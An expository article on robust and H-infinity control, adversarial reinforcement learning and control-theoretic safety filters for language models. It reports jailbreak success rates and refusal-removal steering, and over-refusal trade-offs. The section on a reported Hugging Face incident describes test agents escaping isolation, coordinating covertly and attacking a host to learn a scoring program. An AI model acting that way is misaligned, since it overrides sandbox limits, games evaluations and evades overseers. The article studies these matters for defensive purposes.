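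Keeping the link between the days makes the problem much harder. The worst p for Monday then depends on what the policy does on Tuesday, so a computer can no longer work through the states one at a time. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that the problem is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that the Bellman equation loses its error-shrinking property without rectangularity.

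One compromise is an *s-rectangular* set, which links the actions within each state but not across states. If a single day offered two bets, one paying 10 for rain and the other paying 10 for dry weather, the first would guarantee an expected payoff of 4 and the second 2. Choosing between them by a coin toss would guarantee an expected payoff of 5, whatever p is. The best policy for such a set may therefore choose actions at random.

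*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes wider sets, in which some states share common factors. Sharing a factor doesn't change the worst case when the same value is worst for all of those states. For example, if both the Monday and Tuesday bets paid out for rain, the adversary would choose 0.4 on both days even if it could choose each day's value separately.

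### A game against the disturbance

In control engineering, the adversary usually chooses a disturbance instead of a probability. H-infinity control then becomes a game. The controller tries to minimize, and its opponent to maximize, the integral over time of

x² + u² − γ²w²,

where x is the state, u the command and w the disturbance. The opponent pays γ² for each unit of squared disturbance, so it pushes only where pushing does enough damage.

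In the earlier example, dx/dt = x + 2u + w, the opponent's best choice for γ = 1 is w = x. This pushes the state away from zero, and pushes harder the further away the state already is. For γ = 0.6, the best choice is w = 5.7x. The example has no solution when γ is 0.5 or below, because the penalty on disturbance is then too small for any controller to keep the total finite.

Around 2000, Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought this game into *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a policy from rewards by trial and error. They trained a controller and a disturber together on a simulated pendulum. Near the upright position, the learned policies matched those from linear H-infinity theory. In the harder task of swinging the pendulum up, their controller worked despite changes in weight and friction that made ordinary reinforcement learning fail.

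Lerrel Pinto and colleagues extended the approach to deep networks in 2017. Their adversary applied forces to simulated robots. They trained the controller and the adversary in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned. The controllers performed better when test conditions changed, and scored higher even when no adversary was present.

The method can be unstable, however. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, explain that the adversary may learn faster than the controller and apply such large forces that the controller stops improving. Their own method, CoDRA, has the adversary maximize the ratio

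(total cost) / (total squared disturbance),

while the controller minimizes it. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples.

The ratio resembles the square of the H-infinity norm, but Lee and Lee disclaim any formal H-infinity guarantee because the ratio describes one trained adversary, not the worst possible disturbance. The ratio as written also grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks to zero, because a pendulum that starts slightly off balance has some cost even without a disturbance. The training procedure removes this problem by adding 1 to each total when it scales the gradients.

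Lee and Lee trained each method twenty times on two simulated pendulums. They then removed the adversary and tested the controllers with constant forces or changed masses.

| Test | Mean cost, CoDRA | Mean cost, best rival | Best rival's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, no force | 0.08 | 0.91 | Random forces |
| Double pendulum, force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 | Pinto's adversary |
| Double pendulum, force of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 | Pinto's adversary |
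| Double pendulum, light lower link and heavy upper link | 6.17 | 1.65 | Adversary that sometimes replaces the action |
| Single pendulum, no force | 1.91 | 0.59 | Pinto's adversary |
| Single pendulum, force of 6 | 34.1 | 28.5 | Pinto's adversary |

CoDRA helped most on the double pendulum, where a fall ends the attempt. At a force of 4, it fell in 8% of attempts, while the other methods in the main comparison each fell in at least 54%. On the single pendulum, the gap between CoDRA and the best other method was within the variation between training runs. Even with no force, CoDRA's cost on the double pendulum was about one-thirtieth that of ordinary training, so some of its advantage may come from learning to balance better in general. The tests also used fixed forces, so they don't measure the worst case.

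### Attacks on the agent's observations

An attacker, or a faulty sensor, can also change what an agent observes while the true state stays the same. Developers can limit the damage by penalizing policies whose actions change sharply when the observation changes slightly. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, justify this penalty with the bound

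(return without attack) − (return under the worst attack) ≤ 2R·D / (1 − β)².

Here R is the largest absolute reward that one step can give. D measures how much the worst observation changes the agent's action probabilities, averaged over states. It ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The bound corrects a constant in an earlier result.

The bound is also very loose. With β = 0.99 and R = 1, its right-hand side is 20,000·D. Total returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the gap can never exceed 200, and the bound is informative only if D is below 1%.

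Andam and colleagues derived similar bounds for two other training methods. One trains on the loss that the worst observations would cause, and the other favours actions with good worst-case returns. Both bounds include the penalty on D as an extra term, which may explain why adding the penalty to either method had helped in practice.

Andam and colleagues also turned the penalty into a constraint. The developer sets how much return the agent may lose under attack, for example 20%, and training raises the weight on robustness whenever the estimated loss exceeds this limit. To make training work, they dropped one term of the bound, estimated its constants from observed data and rescaled the gradients, so training aims for the limit but does not guarantee that the agent will stay within it.

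They tested eight methods on three simulated robots, using 2,328 trained attackers for each method and robot. For each robot, the table compares the method that had the highest return without attack to the one that held up best under attack.

| Robot | Highest return without attack | Same method, attacked | Most robust method without attack | Most robust method, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,903 | 3,728 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
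| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 | 185 | 5,585 | 4,644 |

On Walker2d, making the agent robust lowered its return without attack by 13% but raised its return under attack from almost nothing to 4,644. On Hopper, it lowered the return without attack by 26%, and the agent still lost much of its return under attack. A stricter limit did not always help. Under one type of attack on HalfCheetah, the return of one of the constrained methods was 4,680 with a limit of 20% but 888 with a limit of 10%. The returns under attack are probably somewhat too high, because Andam and colleagues used attacks to choose which trained agents to report.

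Real sensor errors often persist or grow instead of changing at random from one step to the next. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study attacks with this kind of memory. If p_t is the change to the observation at step t, their attacker must satisfy

|p_t − p_{t−1}| ≤ e_t, where e_t = e_{t−1} + α·|p_{t−1}|.

With α = 0.5 and an initial allowance of 0.01, an attacker who always pushes in the same direction can reach changes of 0.01, 0.025, 0.053 and 0.106 in the first four steps. The allowance e_t never shrinks, so it soon stops limiting the attacker. If an overall limit of 0.1 also applies, by the seventh step the attacker can jump from any permitted change to any other.

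Xu and colleagues train agents that must keep a safety cost, such as damage from collisions, below a threshold. They estimate the worst future cost with a robust Bellman equation, which assumes the attacker can make the agent take any action that some permitted observation would produce. The printed formula for training this estimate uses a minimum where the definition uses a maximum, which is probably a misprint.

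Xu and colleagues report that, in the best cases across four tasks, their method cut the safety cost under attack by a factor of 191 and raised the reward by a factor of 1.34. The equation leaves out the memory and allows the attacker to choose afresh at every step, which makes it conservative. If the overall limit stays the same, restricting how fast the attack can change cannot make the worst attack stronger. Earlier defences that fail against coupled attacks were therefore not robust to the worst independent attack either.

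### Certified neural controllers

Certifying a learned controller requires a proof that covers its whole future. Engineers can build this from a *storage function* V, a measure of the energy stored in the system, which is zero at rest and never negative. If every step satisfies

V(next state) − V(current state) ≤ γ²|d|² − |e|²,

where d is the disturbance and e the error, then adding up the steps shows that a system starting from rest has a gain of at most γ. This extends the H-infinity bound to nonlinear systems. Because the inequality may hold only near the target, the proof must also show that the system never leaves the region where it holds.

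Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train the controller and the storage function together. A gradient search looks for states and disturbances that violate the conditions, and training adjusts both networks to remove the violations. After training, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, checks the conditions over the whole region.

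The method was tested on an inverted pendulum with limited motor torque. The baseline replaces the system's nonlinear parts, including the neurons and the torque limit, with quadratic constraints. The table gives the area of the certified region, in units of angle times angular speed.

| Method | Gain of at most 100 | Stable if torque is up to 25% wrong | Computing time for the gain test |
|---|---|---|---|
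| Quadratic constraints alone | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| Verifier, before training | 8.2 | 6.0 | 9 minutes |
| Verifier, trained storage function | 10.8 | 7.1 | 36 minutes |
| Verifier, trained storage function and controller | 12.5 | 8.1 | 32 minutes |

In the gain test, the certified region grew by a factor of 78. The verifier accounted for a factor of 51 before any training, and training then enlarged the region by another 52%. The method still uses quadratic constraints to describe the unknown torque error.

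The gain limit is weak. The largest allowed disturbance is 0.075 newton-metres, so a gain of 100 would permit a typical error of 7.5 in angle and speed combined, while a pendulum hanging straight down is only 3.1 radians from upright. The proof that the state stays inside the region is more useful, but the controller has only eight neurons, and the proof covers a simulation in 0.01-second steps, not the continuous motion of a real pendulum.

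### Learning the model and covering the remaining error

An engineer who can run experiments doesn't have to accept a large uncertainty set. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proposed a procedure for linear systems with unknown coefficients, which they called Coarse-ID control:

1. Run N experiments with random commands.
2. Fit the coefficients by least squares.
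3. Bound the error of the fit.
4. Design a controller that performs well for every model within that bound.

A one-state example shows why the third step matters. Suppose a server's temperature follows x_{t+1} = 1.01·x_t + u_t, so an uncorrected error grows by 1% per step, and the penalty on cooling effort is 1,000 times the penalty on temperature error. If a few noisy experiments give an estimate of 0.95 for the factor 1.01, the server appears to cool by itself. The regulator designed for 0.95 corrects only 0.9% of the error per step, which is less than the 1% growth, so the temperature keeps rising slowly. If the engineer knows that the estimate could be off by 0.07, the true factor may be as high as 1.02, and a robust design must correct more than 2% per step.

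In *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, Matni reports a similar simulation with three connected servers. Even with the more accurate estimates, the design that ignored the model error failed to stabilize the temperatures about 10% of the time.

Dean and colleagues proved that, with enough experiments, their controller stabilizes the true system and costs more than the best possible controller by a fraction of at most about

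C · √((n + p) · log(1/δ) / N).

Here n is the number of states, p is the number of commands, and C depends on the system. Running four times as many experiments halves the bound. The result may fail with probability δ, because the third step gives only a statistical limit on the error. So the worst-case guarantee in the fourth step holds only if the true system lies inside the estimated set.

Robust design matters most when data are scarce. In 2019 Horia Mania, Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht, three of the same researchers, showed that once the estimate is accurate enough, the excess cost of the naive design shrinks with the square of the estimation error. The excess cost then falls roughly as 1/N, faster than the bound for the robust design.

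### The price of robustness in linear control

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses adversarial training, borrowed from machine learning, to study how much ordinary performance a controller loses when it is made robust. The paper adds a worst-case disturbance with limited average energy to the regulator's usual random noise. The best controller is of a type already known from H-infinity theory, with a target γ that depends on the disturbance's energy limit and the noise.

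The formulas are easy to work out for the system x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + noise, with equal penalties on the state x and the command u. The controller is u = −k·x.

| Target γ | k | Worst-case gain achieved | Extra cost under ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary regulator) | 0.62 | 1.90 | |
| 2.83 | 0.68 | 1.78 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.66 | 3.4% |
| 1.73 | 0.82 | 1.57 | 7% |
| 1.41 (the limit) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 24% |

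Achieving the first half of the possible reduction in worst-case gain worsens performance by about 3%, and achieving the second half worsens it by another 20%. An engineer can therefore get useful robustness with little loss of performance by stopping well short of the H-infinity optimum.

Lee and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the extra cost, and for large γ both shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴. Doubling γ therefore divides the extra cost by about sixteen. Both bounds require γ to exceed its smallest possible value by some margin, so they describe the part of the trade-off where the extra cost is small.

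The upper bound on the extra cost is larger for a system with poor *controllability*, meaning that its commands have little influence on some part of the state. The lower bound is larger if disturbances easily move the state under the ordinary regulator. Lee and colleagues simulated a system with two linked states and found that the extra cost rose steadily as they weakened the link through which the command reached one of them.

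They also tested the controller on a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under purely random noise, the ordinary regulator did best and the adversarially robust controller came close. When the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the adversarially robust controller beat the ordinary regulator, a pure H-infinity controller and a mixture of the two designs. The regulator is designed for zero-mean noise and the H-infinity controller for a pure adversary, and neither describes this drifting noise well. These results assume a linear system and exact measurements of the whole state, so they don't cover the estimator that removed the regulator's margins in Doyle's counterexample.

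## Feedback control of language models and other generative systems

Engineers have at least approximate equations for how a pendulum or an aircraft moves, but nobody has such equations for what a language model will write or what will happen when someone acts on it. Researchers have nevertheless begun to fit language models with *safety filters*, components that override a proposed action when it would take the system out of a set of safe states. Control engineers developed these filters for vehicles and robots, where physics determines which states are safe.

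### Reachable sets

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s² on a dry road, but only by 5 m/s² on the most slippery road the designer wants to cover, so it needs 25 metres to stop on the dry road and 40 metres on the slippery one. If the car is 30 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but on the slippery road it can no longer avoid the wall.

The *backward reachable set* contains all the states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure, whatever the controller does. Engineers compute it as a game. Let ℓ(s) be the distance to failure in state s, with negative values for failure itself. The value of a state is

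V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over u of min over w of V(next state) },

where u is the command and w the disturbance. This resembles the robust Bellman equation, but it keeps the smallest distance along the way instead of adding up rewards. A computer starts with V = ℓ and applies the equation repeatedly, looking one step further ahead each time. States with a negative V form the backward reachable set. For the car, V is d − v²/10, the distance left after full braking on the slippery road.

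Calculating V exactly usually requires a grid of states. With 100 grid values for each number in the state, the car's grid has 10,000 points, and the grid for a system with ten numbers in its state has 10²⁰. Engineers therefore often train a neural network to approximate V for larger systems.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) divides a safety filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that scores each proposed action, and a rule for switching to the fallback. In the car example, the fallback is full braking and the monitor checks V. The least restrictive filter does not override the driver until V reaches zero, which at 20 m/s happens 40 metres from the wall.

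### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* makes the filter act earlier and more gradually. The engineer chooses a function b that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

db/dt ≥ −α·b,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, b may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. The inequality keeps b(t) at or above b(0)·e^(−αt), so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

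For the car, let b = d − v²/10, and let u be the rate of braking. Then db/dt = −v + v·u/5, and the inequality becomes

u ≥ 5·(1 − α·b/v).

The table gives the least braking that the filter accepts at 20 m/s when α is 0.5 per second.

| Distance to the wall | b | Least braking |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | none |
| 60 m | 20 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 | 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

The filter never requires braking harder than 5 m/s² while the car is in the safe set, so the brakes can always provide it. Other functions that separate safe states from crashes may lack this property. If the engineer used the distance alone, b = d, the inequality would become v ≤ α·d. A car doing 20 m/s at 40 metres satisfies this, but to keep satisfying it, the car would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is impossible even on the dry road. A barrier function must therefore reflect what the controller can still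 do, as well as which states count as failures.

### Tokens and layers as time steps

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, passing activations through dozens of layers to choose each one. In an interview with Scallan (2026), published as *Controllable AI and the power of local knowledge*, the control theorist Carmen Amo Alonso described the sequence of tokens as one trajectory and the computation across layers as another, and a controller can act on either.

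With layers as time steps, the system is

x_{t+1} = f_{t+1}(x_t + θ_t),

where x_t is the activation after layer t, f_{t+1} is the next layer, and θ_t is a correction that the controller adds. The prompt sets the initial state. The model's parameters stay fixed, unlike in latent adversarial training.

Adding such corrections is called *activation steering*. The simplest method averages the activations over each of two collections of text, for example toxic and harmless, and adds a multiple of the difference between the averages to the model's activations as it generates text. The correction is the same whether or not the text was about to become toxic.

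### The smallest correction

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, use feedback to decide when to push and how hard. They first train a *probe* for each layer, a linear classifier that estimates from the activation x how likely the text is to be toxic. The estimate depends on W·x, where W lists the probe's weights. If it exceeds a limit p, the controller adds

θ = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − W·x) · W / ‖W‖²,

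which is the shortest vector that brings the estimate down to p. Otherwise it adds nothing.

Suppose the activation has only two numbers, x = (0.4, 0.2), and the weights are W = (3, 4). Then W·x is 2, which the probe converts to a toxicity estimate of 88%. To meet a limit of 10%, W·x has to fall to −2.2. The shortest correction that achieves this is about (−0.50, −0.67), which has a length of 0.84.

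Cheng and Amo Alonso solve this problem separately for each layer. A joint solution would have to account for how each correction changes the later layers, and computing it would slow the generation of every token. The layer-by-layer solution still enforces every limit, but its total correction may be larger than necessary.

The experiments used three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probes were right about 90% of the time for toxicity and 80% for sentiment. The corrected activations always scored within the chosen range, but some of the generated texts were still toxic or negative. Stricter limits made such texts less common, though even the strictest did not eliminate them. The method was competitive with prompting and two other steering methods, and its text stayed more natural. However, the same automatic classifier labelled the training texts for the toxicity probes and graded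 the final output, so its mistakes would not show up in the results.

In another test, Cheng and Amo Alonso steered the output for English prompts towards Spanish, using probes they had trained on news, travel guides and textbooks. The table gives the average probability, according to a language classifier, that the output was Spanish.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
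| Similar to the training texts | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Gemma often drifted into other Romance languages, such as French or Portuguese. The formula guarantees that the activation is inside the allowed region, so these failures occurred because the region no longer corresponded to Spanish text.

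### Adding memory to the correction

Ordinary steering resembles *proportional control*, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the present error. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, make this comparison and add the two other terms of the standard industrial controller, known as PID:

u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k−1)).

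Here r(k) is the gap at layer k between the average desired activation and the average actual one, and the three K's are constants.

Suppose each layer passes on whatever error remains and adds 1 unit of its own. A proportional controller that removes half the error at every layer settles at an error of 2, since half of 2 plus 1 is 2 again. With the middle term, the error can reach zero because the running total keeps growing until it cancels the added unit. The correction often overshoots first, and the last term, which responds to changes in the error, dampens the overshoot.

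Nguyen and colleagues measured how often two models continued a prompt with toxic text. The rate fell from 4.2% to 0.5% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% for Llama-3-8B. The strongest similar method without the extra terms reached 0.7% and 1.2%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the extra terms account for little of the improvement. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models scored 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points lower than they did without steering.

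The same method can make a model less safe. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B away from refusing, it complied with 92.7% of harmful requests, compared with 90.4% for the best competing method.

Despite its name, the method uses little feedback once the model is running. The errors r(k) are averages over training texts, so a developer computes the vectors in advance and uses the same ones for every prompt. For any particular text, this is open-loop control. The stability proof also assumes that each layer, together with the proportional correction, shrinks the average error. The proof describes where the error eventually settles, but Llama-3-8B has only 32 layers, so the error may not settle before the last one.

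### Learned barriers

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply the barrier inequality, treating each token as a time step. They train small neural networks to give a positive score b to the activations of safe responses and a negative score to those of unsafe ones. They use every token in an unsafe response as an unsafe example, including harmless opening words.

Let h_t be the activation at one chosen layer for token t, so that the model's own change is h_t − h_{t−1}. When b falls below zero, the controller replaces this change with the nearest vector u that satisfies

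∇b·u + α·b ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the direction in which the safety score rises fastest. A short formula gives the answer in 2.4 milliseconds per token. SaP, the closest rival, uses linear boundaries and searches for its correction, which takes at least 140 milliseconds.

Unlike the car's brakes, which are limited, this controller can set the activation to any value. The uncertainty is whether b marks the right states. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on b being correct, and that the guarantee covers activations, not the text.

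Tests of the method used nine standard ways of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. The same nine had supplied the method's training data, though with different requests. The tests also included an *adaptive attack*, which optimizes its prompts against the defended model and was not used in training.

| Model | Standard attacks: undefended | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: undefended | SaP | BarrierSteer |
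|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

BarrierSteer stopped almost all of the standard attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across runs. On Llama-2-7B, a safety reminder in the prompt also cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2%, but it made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

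Stronger steering makes the model less useful. The controller acts on states that are already outside the safe set, and a larger α makes it return them faster. When Tran and colleagues raised α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 25% to 3%. But the share of harmless requests the model refused in a test of over-refusal rose from 29% to 77%, and its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%. Control engineers would call the larger setting conservative. Even at the default setting, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 25% to 13%, which the paper's summary doesn't mention.

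Developers can also use a whole turn of a conversation as the time step. *TRACE* (2026) describes one such method, NBF-LLM, which learns a barrier on a numerical summary of the dialogue and blocks turns that would move the conversation into the unsafe region. NBF-LLM's training conversations came from four kinds of multi-turn attack on a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Guardrails with a fallback

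Most guardrails for language models block outputs that a classifier flags. For an *agent*, a model that acts on its surroundings, doing nothing may also be dangerous. If a model steering a car refuses to act when an obstacle approaches, the car hits the obstacle.

Pandya and colleagues therefore built ReGuard, a guardrail with all three parts of a safety filter. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter language model to estimate a version of V from text. Their equation uses the expected value of the next state, whereas the game against a disturbance uses the worst-case value, so ReGuard has no worst-case guarantee.

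In the main test, a simulated vehicle had to cross a field of obstacles. The model received a written description of the vehicle's surroundings and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. The table shows the results when each guardrail controlled the vehicle for the whole run.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with direct access to positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
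| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Newer general models may do better than the last two rows suggest. ReGuard's monitor also overestimated its fallback, flagging only 56% of the proposed actions from which the fallback would fail to recover.

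When the guardrails only supervised another model, ReGuard again had the highest success rate. A monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash helped little, even when Pandya and colleagues paired it with a good fallback policy, because the monitor raised the alarm only after the car had entered the backward reachable set. This comparison is the clearest evidence among these experiments that a control concept adds something to ordinary classification.

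The other tests give weaker evidence for ReGuard. In a simulated shop, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout, and ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. In a third test, ReGuard advised a driver simulated by another language model when the driver was about to do something risky. The failure rate fell from 55% to 25%, and from 68% to 57% for a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. But Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct action in advance, so it only had to phrase the advice persuasively.

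### Proposals to put control theory at the centre of AI safety

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, needs formal control theory. According to Perrier, much alignment research reports observations about particular models that are hard to generalize or compare. Control theory offers precise models, stated limits on uncertainty and proofs that hold across a whole range of conditions. Perrier also argues that researchers rarely study how safeguards interact, and proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware through training and model behaviour to regulation. Each layer would guarantee properties that the next layer could rely on.

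Perrier illustrates the idea with two equations, in which training changes the parameters w by a chosen amount plus noise, and a safety score is c·w plus noise, with c known. A regulator then keeps the score near a target. In a real network, this linear formula holds at best for small parameter changes. Perrier suggests LQG control for linking the two layers, but Doyle's counterexample showed that LQG control does not guarantee stability margins, so a designer would have to check them separately.

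Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, are more cautious about borrowing the methods directly. Control theory starts from explicit equations, whereas a trained network represents its behaviour only implicitly. Control systems can also influence their surroundings, while most AI systems are only exposed to them. The two fields also use some terms differently. Some machine-learning researchers call a model stable if its predictions hold when the data changes, but control engineers use the word for how a system behaves over time. Ullrich and colleagues therefore propose new general definitions of stability, robustness and sensitivity, under the name "data control".

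In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a related approach called *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe their steering method as a concrete instance of these principles. However, the method proves only that a probe's score stays within a range, and it does not model how the text affects its readers.

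The two position papers offer arguments and frameworks but do not test whether their approach makes an AI system safer. The steering and guardrail experiments used small models and narrow tasks. They show that a controller can keep activations inside a learned region and that this often improves the output. None of this work proves that a language model's output is safe.

### Objections and replies

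One objection is that no one has a trustworthy model of a language model or its surroundings. BarrierSteer assumes that the controller can freely set how the activation changes at each token, and ReGuard needs a simulator that detects failures reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge in many settings. Perrier replies that control theory can also handle uncertain systems by bounding the probability of failure. This is a weaker guarantee than ruling failure out, and the probabilities still have to come from a model. Restricting the task is a stronger reply. In the simulated shop, the distance to failure is exactly the budget minus the cart total, which can be calculated without a learned model.

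A separate difficulty is that learned safe sets can be wrong. An engineer can measure how well brakes work on a wet road, but Tran and colleagues inferred their safe set from labelled responses, and an adaptive attacker found many unsafe responses in or near it. A probe can also become outdated as new topics arise, so it would need monitoring in use. Cheng and Amo Alonso respond that any steering method that learns from data has this limitation.

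A designer could also include the probe's errors in the uncertainty set. If the true weights may differ from W by a vector of length up to ε, the worst-case score is W·x + ε‖x‖, and the controller can keep that sum below the limit. In the two-number example, an ε of 1 raises the worst-case score from 2 to 2.45. However, the designer would have to establish ε for texts unlike the training data, and Gemma's results in Spanish suggest that it may be large for such texts.

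People also disagree about what counts as safe. ReGuard enforces one fixed specification, and Pandya and colleagues leave specifications for different stakeholders to future work. BarrierSteer lets developers train separate barriers and combine them. Combining 14 barriers for different kinds of harm reduced the rate of harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%, while a single barrier reduced it to 4.7% on average. Combining barriers can meet several demands at once, but not when one group wants the model to answer a question and another wants it to refuse.

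### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation published in August 2026 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

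An uncertainty set for this test would surely have included attempts to break into computers, since the test measured hacking skill. The designer would not have needed to foresee the motive, because a worst-case set covers an action regardless of the reason for it.

The cooperation between agents is harder to classify. A designer who trusted that the agents were isolated would have analysed each one separately and left the message board out of the uncertainty set. Control engineers make the same kind of assumption when they rule out coupling between channels, and even a tiny amount of coupling can then make the loop unstable.

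Communication between agents is easy to add to the disturbance set but hard to analyze, because 1,200 agents form about 719,000 pairs and any pair could exchange messages. Blocking all unapproved network traffic would cover every pair at once. That guarantee assumes that the blocking software has no exploitable flaw, and the worst case is a group of agents skilled at finding such flaws.

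## Sensitivity of an output to its inputs

A worst-case guarantee covers only the errors in the uncertainty set, so a designer with dozens of uncertain quantities needs to know which of them matter. *Sensitivity analysis* measures how variation in a model's inputs or assumptions changes its output. It is broader than the sensitivity function of a feedback loop, which describes only the effect of disturbances.

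*Local* sensitivity is a derivative, the rate at which the output changes as one input moves slightly from a chosen point. *Global* sensitivity divides the output's variance among the inputs as they vary over their whole ranges.

### The adjoint method in three steps

Suppose a system starts at x₀ = 1 and follows x_{t+1} = x_t² + u_t, with the commands u₀ = 1, u₁ = −3 and u₂ = 2. An engineer wants to know how sensitive the final state x₃ is to each command. Estimating this by changing the commands one at a time takes an extra simulation per command. The *adjoint method*, which comes from optimal control, computes the derivatives of x₃ with respect to all the commands in one backward pass.

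Simulating forward gives x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3. Now define

L = x₃ − p₁(x₁ − x₀² − u₀) − p₂(x₂ − x₁² − u₁) − p₃(x₃ − x₂² − u₂).

Every bracket is zero in any simulation, so L equals x₃ whatever values the p's have. The engineer can therefore choose p's for which small changes in x₁, x₂ and x₃ have no effect on L. Working backward from the end, this requires

p₃ = 1, p₂ = 2x₂·p₃ = 2, p₁ = 2x₁·p₂ = 8.

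The commands now affect L only through p₁u₀ + p₂u₁ + p₃u₂, so the three derivatives are 8, 2 and 1. As a check, raising u₀ by 0.01 raises x₃ by 0.082. Although the system is nonlinear, the backward pass is linear because each p is a fixed multiple of the next one.

The p's are the costates that Seidman and colleagues used in adversarial training. The calculation is backpropagation when the time steps are layers, the commands are parameters and the loss replaces x₃. The forward pass computes the layers' outputs, the backward pass computes the costates, and each parameter's gradient is its direct effect on its layer multiplied by that layer's costate. The blog post *Mates of Costate* (2016) derives the method this way for a neural network and for a linear control system. *Method of Adjoints* (Ong and Deisenroth, 2020) concludes that "Backpropagation is just ... the method of adjoints", and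 the lecture post *Reticulating Splines* credits the control theorist Arthur Bryson with inventing it. For a network with a billion parameters, the method replaces a billion extra runs with one backward pass.

The derivatives can become extreme over many steps, as *Mates of Costate* points out for unstable systems. If x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t, the derivative of x₂₀ with respect to u₀ is about 2,200. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 1.5, it is about 0.000002.

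A derivative also describes only the effect of small changes. In the three-step example, raising u₀ by one unit raises x₃ by 35, not by the 8 that the derivative predicts. Lowering u₀ by one unit also raises x₃, from 3 to 6, although the derivative predicts a fall of 8.

### Sobol' indices

Global analysis treats the inputs as random variables that vary over their whole ranges. Two measures, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', are standard when the inputs are independent. The *first-order index* of input X_i is

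S_i = Var( E[Y | X_i] ) / Var(Y),

the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed X_i. The *total index* is

T_i = E[ Var(Y | all inputs except X_i) ] / Var(Y),

the share that would remain, on average, if someone fixed everything else. The total index also includes *interactions*, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

Let Y = X₁·X₂, where both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3, so Y has a variance of 1/9. Fixing X₁ at any value leaves the mean of Y at 0, so S₁ = 0. Fixing X₂ leaves Y with a variance of X₂²/3, which averages 1/9, so T₁ = 1. By symmetry, S₂ = 0 and T₂ = 1.

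| Output | Derivatives at the origin | First-order indices | Total indices |
|---|---|---|---|
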